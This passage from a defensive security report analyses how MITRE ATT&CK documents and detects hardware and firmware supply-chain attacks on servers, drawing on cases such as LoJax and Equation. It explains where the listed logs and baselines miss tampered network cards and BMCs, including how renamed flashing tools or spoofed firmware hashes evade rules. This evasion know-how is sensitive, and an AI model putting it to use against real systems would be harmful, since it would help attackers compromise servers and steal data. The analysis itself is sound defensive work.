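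Some other recent boot malware has no known victims. Bootkitty, which ESET described in November 2024, was the first UEFI bootkit made for Linux, and students in a South Korean training programme had created it. In September 2025 ESET described HybridPetya, ransomware that could place code in the boot partition and, on some outdated computers, get past Secure Boot. ESET knew of it from samples uploaded to a malware-sharing site and saw no sign of attacks using it. These programs matter to anyone running Linux servers as examples of what is possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often attackers use boot malware.

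The most disputed case comes from an October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek report, which alleged that Chinese operatives had arranged for tiny chips to be added to the server motherboards of the American company Supermicro during manufacture. The chips were supposedly connected to the BMC. Bloomberg wrote that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that 17 unnamed people had confirmed parts of the story.

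Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's reporting in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. In December 2018 Supermicro said an outside firm had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further article in 2021, which Supermicro also disputed.

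Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. If thousands had been in use, somebody outside the companies would probably have found one by now, particularly since many researchers went looking after the article appeared. An operation limited to a few boards for chosen customers would be much harder to rule out. In late 2018, a researcher demonstrated that a small added part could interfere with a Supermicro BMC, but this shows only that the attack is feasible.

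| Case | How it came to light | Evidence of a real victim | Place in the eight entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkVishnya | Investigation of bank thefts | At least eight banks | Hardware Additions |
| LoJax | Research on altered anti-theft software, then a firmware scan | At least one computer | System Firmware |
| Hacking Team rootkit | Leak of the company's files | None published by 2018 | System Firmware |
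| Equation hard-drive firmware | An odd module on a computer with many infections | A few victims | Component Firmware |
| NSA interception | Leak of classified documents | The agency's own account | None |
| MosaicRegressor | Suspicious firmware images found during an investigation | Altered firmware images | None |
| Cisco firewalls, 2025 | Incident response at government agencies | Several devices | None under ROMMONkit |
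| Supermicro chips | Anonymous sources | None made public | None |

### What MITRE accepts as evidence

MITRE currently bases ATT&CK on behaviour from real intrusions, according to *Contribute*, its page for people who want to suggest additions. MITRE doesn't add hypothetical techniques, "lab-only proofs of concept", or behaviour seen only in red-team exercises, which are simulated attacks that an organisation commissions against itself. Anyone who proposes a technique has to supply references or other evidence that real attackers have used it.

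MITRE also gives priority to commonly used behaviour with clear public references. For new groups and malware, it looks for "broad relevance to the community". A real firmware implant that one group used against a few ministries may still rank low on both counts. This could explain why ATT&CK doesn't include MosaicRegressor, although MITRE doesn't discuss individual omissions.

The rule has not always been this strict. MITRE (2018) and MITRE (2020), two editions of a paper on ATT&CK's design, divide the evidence for a technique into four categories:

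- **Reported:** public sources describe real use.
- **Reported, non-public:** the evidence of real use is private, but public sources show that the technique exists.
- **Underreported:** attackers are probably using the technique, but few reports appear, for example because the information would expose a sensitive source.
- **Unreported:** no public or private source describes real use. Published research that red teams have taken up can fall here.

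MITRE used its discretion with the last two, considering how credible the source was or how likely attackers were to use the technique. It reasoned that attackers had been known to adopt published red-team methods. Both editions also say that most incidents defenders discover never become public, and they allow circumstantial evidence from unpublished incidents.

MITRE created all eight hardware and firmware entries while this broader approach applied. The first was Hardware Additions, on 18 April 2018. Its only example, DarkVishnya, can't have been the original reason for the entry, because Kaspersky didn't make it public until that December. MITRE still writes in the entry that public references are scarce and that many red teams use such devices. Under today's rule, red-team use alone wouldn't justify the entry, but DarkVishnya would.

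MITRE's *Compromise Hardware Supply Chain* entry lists no cases, and its description cites no sources. The entry's only two references are for its advice on boot integrity. Of MITRE's four categories, "underreported" would fit best, because the people who know most about intercepted shipments are intelligence agencies and their targets. But MITRE doesn't publish the category for each entry, so readers can't tell whether MITRE had private evidence or included the technique because it seemed plausible.

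The current rule applies to new proposals and doesn't require MITRE to remove old entries. Keeping this one seems right because many security teams plan their defences from the list of techniques. Deleting the entry would remove hardware tampering from their charts, although the risk would remain.

The 2020 paper says MITRE does not accept "leaked or classified information from any corporation or government" as a basis for threat intelligence. The 2018 edition has nearly the same passage but lacks this sentence. Under this restriction, MITRE could not use the NSA newsletter as a procedure example even if everyone accepted it as genuine.

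MITRE says it generally prefers open sources so that users can trace and evaluate the information, but it gives no separate reason for excluding leaks. One possible reason is that MITRE works for the US government, so citing that government's classified documents would be awkward. The rule excludes the most detailed public account of the behaviour the entry describes.

The Hacking Team rootkit also came from leaked files. MITRE added it in May 2017, before the ban appeared in the design paper, citing Trend Micro's published analysis rather than the files. It's unclear whether MITRE would accept the same evidence now.

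### Grading the evidence instead

MITRE takes a different approach in EMB3D, its catalogue of threats to embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment, such as industrial controllers. EMB3D accepts threats that researchers have only demonstrated, and it rates the maturity of each threat so readers can tell which are proofs of concept. A BMC or a programmable network card is built much like these devices.

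For example, MITRE rates *TID-201*, which covers devices that fail to protect or verify their boot loader, as "Observed Adversarial Technique". Below the rating, MITRE lists five pieces of evidence, each with a quotation: ATT&CK's Bootkit entry, an article on detecting UEFI bootkits, and reports on LoJax, MosaicRegressor and TrickBot's firmware module.

The evidence is weaker than the rating suggests. LoJax, MosaicRegressor and TrickBot are all PC malware, so the examples show the general method but not attacks on embedded devices. The TrickBot quotation describes a module that checks for weaknesses that would let an attacker read, write or erase firmware, not a confirmed implant. One of the five sources is another MITRE catalogue. MITRE prints the evidence next to the rating, so readers can see these limits.

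MITRE also relates TID-201 to ATT&CK's Bootkit technique, but ATT&CK lists LoJax under System Firmware. One MITRE catalogue cites MosaicRegressor as evidence, but the most relevant entry in the other does not mention it.

ATT&CK could adopt something similar without accepting laboratory work. MITRE would only need to show which of its own four categories applied to each entry when it was created, and whether that had changed. Hardware Additions, which has a single case, might then be labelled "reported", and Compromise Hardware Supply Chain "underreported". Someone would have to maintain the labels for about 700 entries, and MITRE might not be able to say much about private evidence. Even so, labels on the few entries with no examples would help defenders interpret them.

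### Are these attacks rare, or rarely found?

Attackers probably seldom alter firmware, because it is difficult and often adds little. On most of the computers where ESET found LoJax, it also found traces of Sednit's ordinary tools, which already gave the group access. The firmware module's advantage was that it could survive a clean-up, which helps only if the victim notices the ordinary malware and tries to remove it.

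According to ESET, the LoJax tool also worked only on fairly old computers or ones with badly configured firmware protection, and its developers had tailored it to one particular firmware image. In a discussion below a Trend Micro article, one of the company's researchers pointed out that a failed remote rewrite could leave the laptop unable to start and alert the victim.

The companies that found these implants considered them exceptional. ESET called firmware attacks "extremely rare" when it announced LoJax. It was promoting its firmware scanner at the time, so it had a commercial reason to make the threat sound common, which makes its statement more credible. Kaspersky thought almost no group other than Equation could rewrite hard-drive firmware, and in a later explanation for general readers it predicted that the ability would stay rare.

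Attackers also have easier ways into a supply chain. MITRE says they often add malicious code to legitimate software, which can reach many customers through one update. Altering hardware usually requires handling each item or controlling a factory.

There is also substantial evidence that defenders miss such attacks. By Kaspersky's account, Equation had operated for about 14 years before the 2015 report. Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims but estimated that there had probably been tens of thousands, because the malware could delete itself. In 2018 ESET said that it was the only major security software vendor with a dedicated layer for scanning firmware. Customers of the other large vendors could have had LoJax without any warning. RAND, writing about attacks on model weights, similarly argues that counting detected operations understates what the most capable attackers do.

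Even a discovered case may go unpublished. A company may keep an incident quiet for legal or commercial reasons, and an intelligence agency that finds a foreign implant may prefer to monitor it without disclosing it. MITRE acknowledges in its design paper that sensitivity about sources and methods can keep a technique out of public reports.

Firmware scanners partly test whether implants are rare or just unnoticed. If many PCs had carried unnoticed firmware implants, the first scanners should have found many old infections. ESET's scanner found LoJax on at least one computer. Kaspersky later added its own firmware scanner, and in 2022 it reported another implant, MoonBounce, which it had found on a single machine. These products run on a very large number of computers, so the few finds suggest that implants in PC system firmware really are rare. The scanners would miss implants that hide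 from them and implants on computers that don't run these products.

No comparable test exists for server parts. Antivirus companies don't routinely scan the firmware of BMCs, network cards and GPUs across millions of machines. The lack of cases involving those parts may mean only that few people have looked for them.

A low overall rate may also understate the risk to particular organisations. Kaspersky suspected that Equation kept its hard-drive module for the most valuable victims or very unusual circumstances, and ESET thought it likely that Sednit installed its firmware module only in very important organisations. A capable attacker also has more reason to consider hardware when a company has closed the easier routes through careful staff, good monitoring and few exposed systems.

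### How much an empty entry can tell us

An empty entry is weak evidence about the true number of attacks, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates. If defenders find 2% of hardware implants and a quarter of those finds become public, each implant has a 0.5% chance of producing a public record. The expected number of records is then 200 × 0.005 = 1 if there are 200 implants in the world, and 0.1 if there are 20.

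The chance that no record appears at all is 0.995 raised to the number of implants, or about 37% for 200 implants and 90% for 20. An empty entry is only about 2.5 times more likely with 20 implants than with 200. Someone who initially thought the two numbers equally likely should now give 20 implants a probability of about 71% and 200 a probability of about 29%, which is too high to dismiss.

The result depends heavily on the share of cases that defenders find, as the table shows. The table is still based on the assumption that a quarter of the cases found become public.

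| Share of implants found | Expected records from 20 implants | Expected records from 200 implants | How much likelier an empty entry is with 20 than with 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 2% | 0.1 | 1 | 2.5 times |
| 20% | 1 | 10 | About 10,000 times |

With good detection, then, an empty entry would be excellent evidence that implants are rare. With very poor detection it is nearly worthless.

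Nobody has measured what share of real cases is found. Kaspersky's figures for the Equation group allow a rough comparison. It counted 500 infections, which would be 2.5% of the total if the "tens of thousands" it estimated were 20,000. But that percentage covers all of the group's malware, most of which is easier to find than altered firmware.

The calculation also assumes that each implant is discovered independently, but in practice one find can expose a whole operation. If the implants came in groups of 20, and finding any one exposed its whole group, the ratio would fall slightly, from 2.5 to about 2.2.

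A published case appears in ATT&CK only if MITRE adds it, and MosaicRegressor shows that MITRE doesn't always do so. If MITRE listed half of the published cases, the ratio would drop to about 1.6. A team that wants to know whether an attack has ever happened should therefore search incident reports as well as ATT&CK's examples.

An empty entry is still evidence against very large numbers of implants. If there were 2,000, the original assumptions would give an expected 10 records and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of none. This is one reason to doubt that altered server boards are as widespread as Bloomberg's story might suggest.

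The NSA's description of its own programme is also direct evidence that the true number of hardware supply-chain compromises isn't zero. The first row of the table is probably the most realistic for network card and BMC firmware, because few owners examine that firmware at all. On those figures, the lack of published cases is little help in telling whether there are 20 implants or 200.

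## Would the published detection guidance reveal a tampered server?

ATT&CK's detection strategies would probably not reveal a server that was altered before delivery, partly because several of the logs MITRE names for that case contain nothing about hardware or firmware. The strategies give defenders a reasonable chance of noticing an attacker who rewrites firmware from the server's own operating system, and some chance of noticing a newly connected device.

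### What MITRE tells defenders to look for

Each analytic lists events and logs, along with "mutable elements", which are values the defender has to fill in. The table covers the five strategies that matter most for servers, all of which MITRE released with v18 in October 2025.

| Strategy | Platforms | Events to look for | Main logs | What the defender supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DET0368, hardware supply chain | Windows, Linux, macOS | Changed firmware versions, failed signature or attestation checks, a changed device inventory, then unfamiliar drivers or programs | Windows Security and code-integrity logs, Sysmon; Linux audit and fwupd logs; macOS unified log and security events | Expected firmware versions and hashes, approved drivers and device IDs |
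| DET0069, hardware additions | Windows, Linux, macOS | A new USB, Thunderbolt or PCIe device, followed by a new program, disk or network address | Windows device events, Sysmon; Linux kernel messages; records of network addresses handed out | Approved devices and network addresses, time window, servers that should have no USB devices |
| DET0278, pre-OS boot | Windows, Linux, macOS, network devices | Changes to boot files or boot records outside normal updates, firmware tools that start unexpectedly | Program, file and disk events; Linux audit log; network device configuration logs | Approved update tools, normal package updates, maintenance windows |
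| DET0099, system firmware | Windows, network devices | Firmware writes and update tools outside approved updates | Program, file and disk events; network device configuration logs | Approved tools, firmware hashes, maintenance windows |
| DET0323, component firmware | Windows, Linux, macOS | Unexpected firmware updates or driver loads, direct access to a part's firmware | Driver events, a firmware integrity check, Linux audit and system logs | Firmware hashes, approved drivers, thresholds for disk errors |

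To detect newly connected devices, MITRE recommends linking two or three events. On Linux, the kernel reports a new device while the server is running, a new disk may appear, and a new network interface may request an address. MITRE's *Detect unauthorized or suspicious Hardware Additions (USB/Thunderbolt/Network)* (2025) also suggests a blocklist of names such as "RubberDucky", a USB tool that types commands as a keyboard would. A blocklist catches only careless attackers, because the device supplies its own name. A better setting lists the servers where any USB device should raise an alert. MITRE's examples are domain controllers, which manage logins on Windows networks, and hypervisors, which run virtual machines. GPU servers would fit too, since people rarely need to plug anything into them except during repairs.

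The Linux analytic in MITRE's *Detection Strategy for T1542 Pre-OS Boot* (2025) covers programs that write to boot files and the use of dd (which copies raw data), efibootmgr (which changes boot settings) and flashrom (which reads and writes flash chips). Normal updates also rewrite boot files, so the defender has to supply a list of legitimate updates.

Because the System Firmware entry does not list Linux, MITRE's *Detection Strategy for T1542.001 Pre-OS Boot* (2025) has no Linux analytic. The mention of flashrom under the parent technique is the closest these five strategies come to a Linux rule for detecting changes to the motherboard's firmware.

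The Windows analytic for system firmware has a different gap. MITRE asks the defender for known-good hashes (fingerprints) of the manufacturer's firmware, but the three logs it lists record program starts, new files and raw disk access. None of them contains a firmware hash, so the defender needs a separate tool that reads the flash chip. The disk event, Sysmon event 9, records a program reading a drive directly, but the motherboard's firmware isn't on a drive. MITRE's *Firmware Modification* (2021), which describes the data component, incorrectly lists raw disk access as event 7, which records a program loading a library.

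MITRE's *Detection Strategy for T1542.002 Pre-OS Boot* (2025) covers component firmware, so it applies most directly to network cards and GPUs. Its Linux analytic uses the audit log to record two system calls (requests that programs make to the kernel), ioctl and write. Programs use ioctl for nearly all device control, and software running on Nvidia GPUs uses it constantly, so logging every call on a GPU server would produce far too much data. A team would have to find the request numbers that each manufacturer's update tool uses, which MITRE doesn't list, and log only those. Even then, the log would show that a program had sent a command to a card, but not the firmware it had sent.

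MITRE also mentions "anomalous firmware checksums logged by SMART". SMART, the self-monitoring system in disks, reports errors, wear and temperature, not firmware checksums, and GPUs and network cards don't have it. On Windows, MITRE names the source "firmware:integrity", which isn't a standard Windows log, so some security product would have to produce it.

### Checking the logs in DET0368

MITRE's detection strategy *Hardware Supply Chain Compromise Detection via Host Status & Boot Integrity Checks* (2025) lists eleven event types, counting each event number separately.

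| Event type and log, as MITRE gives them | What it records | Does it carry the signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Security log, 1166 | Nothing documented | No |
| Windows Security log, 7045 | A new service or driver, but in the System log | Only for later changes to Windows |
| Windows code-integrity log | Drivers and system files that fail a signature check | For drivers, not for firmware |
| Sysmon 6 | A driver loads | For unfamiliar drivers |
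| Sysmon 7 | A program loads a library | Weakly |
| Sysmon 10 | One program opens another | Weakly |
| Linux audit log, firmware_update | Nothing, because Linux has no such call | No |
| Linux audit log, kexec_load | A program prepares another kernel to start | Not for firmware |
| Linux fwupd log | Firmware updates that the fwupd service made or attempted | Yes, for those updates only |
| macOS unified log, EFI integrity check | Startup firmware that doesn't match | Yes, on Intel Macs that run the check |
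| macOS es_event_authentication | A user proving their identity | No |

MITRE doesn't explain what it means by Windows event 1166, and a rule that searches the Security log for it will probably never match anything. The list of Security log events published by EventSentry, a company that sells monitoring software, has nothing between 1104 and 4608, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *WinEvtx*, which links Windows events to ATT&CK, has nothing between 1104 and 2002. EventTracker's *Event ID* reference does list an event 1166, but it is a missing-file error from an old Microsoft Exchange mail server.

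Windows records the installation of new services, including kernel drivers, as event 7045 in the System log. The open-source investigation tool Velociraptor looks for it there with its *Windows.Events.ServiceCreation* rule, but a rule that used the log name MITRE gives would miss it. The Security log has a rough equivalent, event 4697, if an administrator has turned on the right auditing. Event 7045 is useful because an attacker who changes firmware from Windows may well install a driver to do it. For equipment tampered with before delivery, it helps only if the implant later installs something in Windows.

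The last step of the Windows analytic is "follow-on process execution", meaning that unfamiliar programs start after the computer does. Sysmon records program starts as event 1, which MITRE includes in its strategy for connected devices but not in this one. This one lists events for driver loads, library loads and programs accessing other running programs. Sysmon doesn't record library loads (event 7) by default, so a team that has installed it may have no record of them.

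Linux has no system call named "firmware_update". The audit system rejects any rule that names an unknown call, so a team that tried to use MITRE's source as written would quickly find the error. Programs update firmware in other ways, including ioctl, writes to special device files and, for network cards, a dedicated kernel interface.

The other audit source, kexec_load, is a real system call that loads a second kernel, which can start without going through the firmware. This could matter for a bootkit, but it doesn't change any firmware. Many servers also load a spare kernel this way at every start so that it can save a report after a crash. MITRE doesn't include kexec_file_load, a newer call that does nearly the same job.

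That leaves fwupd, a service that installs firmware updates on many Linux computers. Its log shows which updates it applied and which failed. An attacker can avoid the log by using another tool. An ordinary administrator can also bypass it, because server manufacturers often supply their own update tools. If a part was altered before it arrived, the log has no entry for it until its first update through fwupd.

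es_event_authentication is part of Apple's interface for macOS security software and describes events such as a password login or a Touch ID scan. MITRE lists it under "File Metadata", where it doesn't belong. The EFI check could reveal altered firmware, but recent Macs with Apple's own chips don't use EFI.

Only two of the eleven event types, fwupd's log and the macOS check, report on firmware. Of these, only fwupd's log is relevant to a Linux GPU server.

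The logs MITRE names don't cover every step in the detection chain it describes. MITRE tells Linux defenders to look for a changed BIOS version, disabled Secure Boot and unexpected devices at startup, but neither the audit log nor fwupd reports these reliably. The kernel log is a better source because Linux normally writes the BIOS version and date there at each start, and often whether Secure Boot is on. MITRE's *Host Status* (2021), which describes the data component that DET0368 uses, lists a source of this kind, "Secure Boot failure, firmware version change" in the boot journal, but DET0368 doesn't refer to it. The Windows analytic mentions boot attestation without naming a log for it.

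The choice of data component may explain some of the mismatch. Host Status, as MITRE defines it, covers the health of security tools such as antivirus software and logging services, not the condition of a server's hardware. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense accordingly links it to events such as "the audit log was cleared".

MITRE has corrected mistakes like these. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Analytics : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists changes between v18 and v19, many of which add event numbers or repair log names. One correction moved Sysmon's program-start event from the Security log to the right place. But after a revision in May 2026, Host Status still listed 1166 and 7045 under the Security log and "firmware_update" under Linux auditing. MITRE made another minor revision to Host Status with v20, so a team should check the live entry before reporting or copying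 any of these.

### Logs from above the altered part

Correcting the names would not solve the more basic problem that nearly all the logs come from the operating system, which cannot inspect most firmware. MITRE's warning about host software in its Pre-OS Boot entry applies to these logs too, and MITRE adds in its Component Firmware entry that altered firmware may also evade integrity checks. Yet the detection strategies attached to both entries rely mainly on host software.

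The operating system can record a firmware change even if it can't examine the result. An administrator's command to change a network card's firmware passes through the operating system before the altered card could control it, so a log of that command can be good evidence. The log is much safer if the server immediately sends it to another machine, because an attacker with administrator rights could delete the local copy. If the attacker stops the logging service first, the gap in the logs is suspicious, and Host Status is the right data component for detecting it.

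The evidence is weaker once the card has been altered. The card can return a false version number, and it can also act without involving the operating system, for instance by copying data that passes through the card. The operating system's logs might then be complete and accurate but contain nothing unusual.

MITRE's guidance for phones is more careful about this limit. In May 2026 MITRE revised *Detection of Compromise Hardware Supply Chain* (2025), the mobile counterpart of DET0368, and told defenders not to infer unobserved activity "from management state alone". A similar warning would help on servers, where a management system may show a green tick next to a firmware version that the card itself supplied. Evidence from outside the operating system, such as attestation by a separate chip, can help if the altered part can't falsify that evidence too.

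### When the baseline includes the tampering

Many of the settings that MITRE asks for are baselines, such as expected versions, approved hashes and normal devices. The easiest way for a company to get these values is to read them from the server when it arrives. If someone altered the server's firmware before then, the company records the altered firmware as normal, and later checks against that baseline find no difference.

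Worse, a clean update might trigger the alert. Suppose a card arrives with altered firmware and the company saves its hash as the baseline. If the company later installs genuine firmware that overwrites the implant, the hash changes. An analyst who trusts the baseline could mistake the genuine firmware for a tampered version and put the old one back.

The table shows how three sources of baseline would perform, assuming the company can read the firmware accurately. If the card returns a false hash, none of them raises an alert.

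| Where the approved hash comes from | One altered card among 1,000 | All 1,000 cards altered alike | Manufacturer's official release altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same card, on arrival | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Other cards of the same model | Alert | No alert | No alert |
| The manufacturer's published hash | Alert | Alert | No alert |

Comparing cards takes little effort and needs no help from the manufacturer, so it is worth doing even though it won't reveal tampering if an attacker altered the whole shipment. Checking against a published hash is better, but manufacturers don't provide one for every part.

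A hash of a whole flash chip can differ between two untampered devices, because a motherboard's chip contains settings that change and network card firmware often includes each card's own address or serial number. The company therefore has to hash only the parts that should be identical, and it needs the manufacturer to tell it where they are.

Boot loaders are easier to check. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for File Creation or Modification of Boot Files* (2025), which covers bootkits, calls for hashes of clean boot files. A company usually installs the operating system itself, so it can calculate these hashes from the distributor's signed package without trusting the new server.

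MITRE's newer guidance for industrial equipment handles baselines better. In *Detection of Firmware Modification* (2026), the defender compares a hash taken after the device restarts with an inventory of authorised firmware, and the alert also requires signs of an unplanned update. The Firmware Modification component, updated for v20, goes further by including as a source any mismatch between what the device reports and a value obtained through a manufacturer's tool or "physical inspection". Another source requires an independently acquired hash and treats odd responses from the device only as supporting evidence. These sources could work for a server's network card, but the five server strategies don't use them.

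The work of keeping a baseline up to date is easy to underestimate. A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 servers, each with 12 parts that run firmware and two updates per part each year, would have 240,000 legitimate changes annually. If the company's records correctly explained 99.9% of them, 240 a year would remain unexplained, or about two every three days. Almost all of these would be clerical mistakes or failed updates. A real implant would appear as one more unexplained change, and an analyst who had closed the last hundred as harmless might well close it too.

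### Three cases

Suppose a team has fixed the event names, collects every log MITRE mentions and runs Linux on its GPU servers.

If someone plugs a card into a running server, which some slots and drive bays allow, the kernel should report a new device. DET0069 tells the defender to watch for such messages. MITRE's pattern for PCIe cards includes the word "added", which the kernel doesn't always use, so the team should test the pattern on its own servers first. If the card then creates a network interface and requests an address, network records can supply a second alert, provided the team keeps a list of known addresses.

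The same person might switch the server off, as technicians normally do to install an internal card, and replace an existing card with one of the same model. The server would report nothing during the swap, and the model number would match after the restart. An alert would depend on someone comparing serial numbers or network addresses, and an altered card could copy the old address. Under DET0368, Linux defenders look for unexpected devices at boot, but MITRE's setting for this is a list of component IDs, which two genuine cards of the same model will usually share. The unexplained shutdown might be the best clue.

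An attacker with administrator rights can rewrite firmware from the operating system. If they run flashrom under its own name, DET0278 should raise an alert. If they rename it or write their own tool, a rule that matches names won't catch it, although the audit log may still show the device access if the team has worked out which ioctl requests to record. If they use the manufacturer's own tool, which is probably on the list of approved tools, the useful evidence is the account and the timing, such as an update at 3 a.m. with no maintenance planned.

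On Windows, LoJax's firmware tools used a legitimate, signed driver to reach the flash chip. Sysmon can record such a driver as it loads, and an allowlist of drivers could flag it. Oddly, MITRE includes driver loads in the strategy for component firmware but not in the one for system firmware, the entry that lists LoJax. Across all the strategies, this second case gives the defender the most alerts, but those alerts depend on getting the logs off the server before the attacker interferes with them. An attacker who instead rewrites the firmware through the server's management controller may leave nothing in any of these logs.

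Suppose a network card arrives with altered firmware but reports the expected version, and its model and serial number match the purchase order. fwupd has no update to log, and the first inventory has no earlier record to compare against. A signature check might fail, but only if some component checks the card's firmware and the attacker couldn't produce a valid signature.

If the implant later installs a driver or program on the server, as LoJax did on Windows, ordinary security tools might detect it. A card that can read the data it carries needs no such program. If it copied model weights and sent them out over its own network port, DET0368 would most likely raise no alert. Switches or firewalls elsewhere on the network might show the traffic, but DET0368 doesn't include network logs.

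| Case | Likely alerts | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Card added to a running server | New device, perhaps a new network address | The kernel message matches the rule |
| Card swapped while the server is off | Possibly none | Someone checks serial numbers |
| Firmware rewritten from the operating system | Update tool, device access or driver load | Good allowlists, and logs sent elsewhere |
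| Card altered before delivery | Possibly none, unless the implant changes the operating system | An independent firmware hash or attestation |

### What the 2025 rebuild improved

The old advice for detecting hardware supply-chain compromise, which Positive Technologies' *T1195.003* still reproduces, recommended physical inspection and checking boot mechanisms against a "known good baseline". It didn't specify which logs to collect or which parts to open. A company with thousands of GPU servers can hardly inspect every one physically, and looking at a card reveals nothing about its firmware.

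The new format is easier to act on. Detection engineers, who write the rules that search logs, had found the old text hard to use. *From Text to Telemetry* (ipninichuck, 2025), a post by a member of Google's staff, calls it "the industry's most important afterthought". The new format names specific logs, so an engineer can tell whether the company collects them. The errors in DET0368 are, in a way, evidence of the improvement, because nobody could have checked the old advice and found a wrong event number.

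But MITRE lost some good advice in the change. Its older firmware guidance recommended reading the BIOS image from the chip and comparing it with a good copy. It also suggested collecting individual UEFI modules and checking them against a clean list, and named CHIPSEC, an open-source tool that can help. For component firmware, it suggested comparing hashes. The new strategies keep the hashes as settings but mostly replace examining firmware with logging programs and drivers. These logs help catch an attacker in the act but are less useful for checking whether a server is already compromised.

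The guidance for Cisco's startup firmware, ROM Monitor, changed in the same way. MITRE used to say that defenders had no documented way to validate it without the vendor's help. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for T1542.004 Pre-OS Boot* (2025) now points to log entries such as upgrade commands and unexpected restarts. These could reveal an unauthorised replacement, but they don't validate the installed firmware, so a defender who suspects an old compromise should still call Cisco.

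Partial signals are still useful because attackers make mistakes, and a firmware implant often exists to support ordinary malware, which is easier to find. MITRE's strategies also omit some real signals. Microsoft's *Secure Boot DB and DBX variable update events* explains that Windows logs successful and failed updates to the lists of trusted and blocked boot software. Detection Wiki describes Windows boot events that record a failed firmware update package, but Windows puts them in an "Analytic" log, a type that is normally switched off.

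Combining weak signals helps less when they all come from the same operating system. Three independent signals that each caught 20% of cases would together catch about 49% (1 − 0.8³). But if all three come from one operating system, an attacker who has stopped its logging, or an implant that never touches it, can defeat them all at once. A fourth log from the same server would probably help less than one from a switch or a separate security chip.

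### Public rules and tests

A team can test a detection rule by safely imitating the attack and checking whether the alert appears. Atomic Red Team is a free library of small tests for this purpose, arranged by ATT&CK technique. Cyberbuff's *T1195.003*, from a public copy of the library's index, lists no test for hardware supply-chain compromise, and cyberbuff's *T1542* lists none for Pre-OS Boot, a parent technique. Both pages contain ATT&CK's old detection text, so they may lag behind the current library.

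Atomic Red Team has a test for System Firmware (T1542.001), but it doesn't change any firmware. It creates a file with the name Windows uses for a program that firmware has supplied. This is a reasonable test of one possible trace of an implant, but passing it shows only that a team can detect that file name on Windows. The team could easily record the result on a chart as coverage of System Firmware.

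The lack of realistic tests is understandable, because a test that rewrites firmware could leave the server unable to start, and testing the supply-chain case properly needs an altered part. A company could still test much of the detection chain with harmless changes. It could install an older official firmware version on a spare server, swap two cards of the same model, or put a wrong hash in the approved list, and see whether anyone notices.

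Public detection rules are also sparse. Detection Wiki lists only two for System Firmware, and they use events that record program starts and new files. Splunk's *Detection* page on boot loaders offers a search that counts the entries each Windows computer reports but doesn't compare them with an approved list. The filter for known-good results is empty until the user fills it in. The search is useful as an inventory, but Splunk labels it T1542.001, so a coverage chart can overstate how well that technique is detected.

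The Center for Threat-Informed Defense found a similar problem with much more common techniques. It studied 144 public rules for Windows security logs and concluded, in a summary on its blog, that ATT&CK labels alone don't show the depth or quality of detection. The labels are even less informative for hardware and firmware, because there are few rules and hardly any tests that could expose a bad one.

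## What do the listed mitigations protect, and what do they leave open?

The six preventive measures that MITRE links to these entries mostly protect the code that starts a server's main processor. They do little about altered firmware in a network card or GPU, where MITRE's detection advice is also weakest. Some current servers already support measures that would help more, but MITRE doesn't describe those measures in the entries.

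| Entry | Boot Integrity (M1046) | Limit Hardware Installation (M1034) | Limit Access to Resource Over Network (M1035) | Update Software (M1051) | Privileged Account Management (M1026) | Audit (M1047) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise Hardware Supply Chain | Yes | | | | | |
| Hardware Additions | | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Pre-OS Boot | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System Firmware | Yes | | | Yes | Yes | |
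| Component Firmware | | | | Yes | | |
| Bootkit | Yes | | | | Yes | |

The table leaves out ROMMONkit and TFTP Boot, which concern only network devices.

### Accounts, updates and audits

Rewriting firmware from the operating system normally requires administrator rights, so limiting those rights (M1026) is probably the most useful of the six mitigations against an attacker who has just broken in. MITRE links M1026 to System Firmware and Bootkit but not to Component Firmware, although changing a network card's firmware usually requires the same rights. M1026 doesn't help once the attacker has an administrator's password, or when a cloud company rents out whole servers and gives every customer administrator rights.

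Updating software (M1051) closes known flaws, including some that let an attacker write firmware without permission. It is the only mitigation listed for Component Firmware, but malware can survive an update. Cyclops Blink, one of the entry's two procedure examples, does so by patching legitimate firmware when the device downloads it, according to MITRE. An update reliably removes an implant only if something the attacker can't alter installs it and checks the result. The component should also refuse older firmware, because a manufacturer's signature on a flawed release usually remains valid after the fix comes out.

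Audit (M1047) is vaguer. For Pre-OS Boot, MITRE recommends scans of "systems, permissions, insecure software, insecure configurations" and doesn't mention firmware. Its advice for TFTP Boot is better, because it tells router owners to check periodically that nobody has modified the system image. The same advice would make sense for a BMC or a network card.

### Keeping out unknown devices

Limit Hardware Installation (M1034) uses security software on the computer to block unknown devices. On a GPU server, blocking every new USB device causes almost no disruption. The mitigation does not stop a card that starts before the security software, or one that reports the model number of an approved card.

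Under M1035, MITRE recommends device certificates and 802.1X, a standard that lets a network switch require a device to identify itself before it can communicate. These measures would have hampered the DarkVishnya thieves, whose laptops and mini-computers had no certificates. MITRE also suggests giving network addresses only to registered devices, which is weaker because a device can choose its own address.

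In its basic form, 802.1X checks a device when it connects but doesn't protect the traffic afterwards. A small device between a server and the switch can let the server log in and then use the same connection. MACsec, a companion standard that encrypts the link, prevents this. Neither standard helps if the altered part is the server's own network card, since the card carries the traffic of a server that has logged in properly.

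### Boot Integrity

MITRE's *Boot Integrity* (2019) is the broadest of the six mitigations and contains four measures: Secure Boot, attestation with a TPM, passwords on the firmware settings, and checks on important files after startup. MITRE links it to every sub-technique of Pre-OS Boot except Component Firmware. It does mention "device firmware" once, under Firmware Corruption, which concerns sabotage.

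MITRE advises readers to check the integrity of the BIOS "to determine if it is vulnerable to modification", which confuses two questions. Comparing fingerprints shows whether someone has changed the firmware. Whether someone could change it depends on the settings that protect the flash chip, so a server can pass one check and fail the other.

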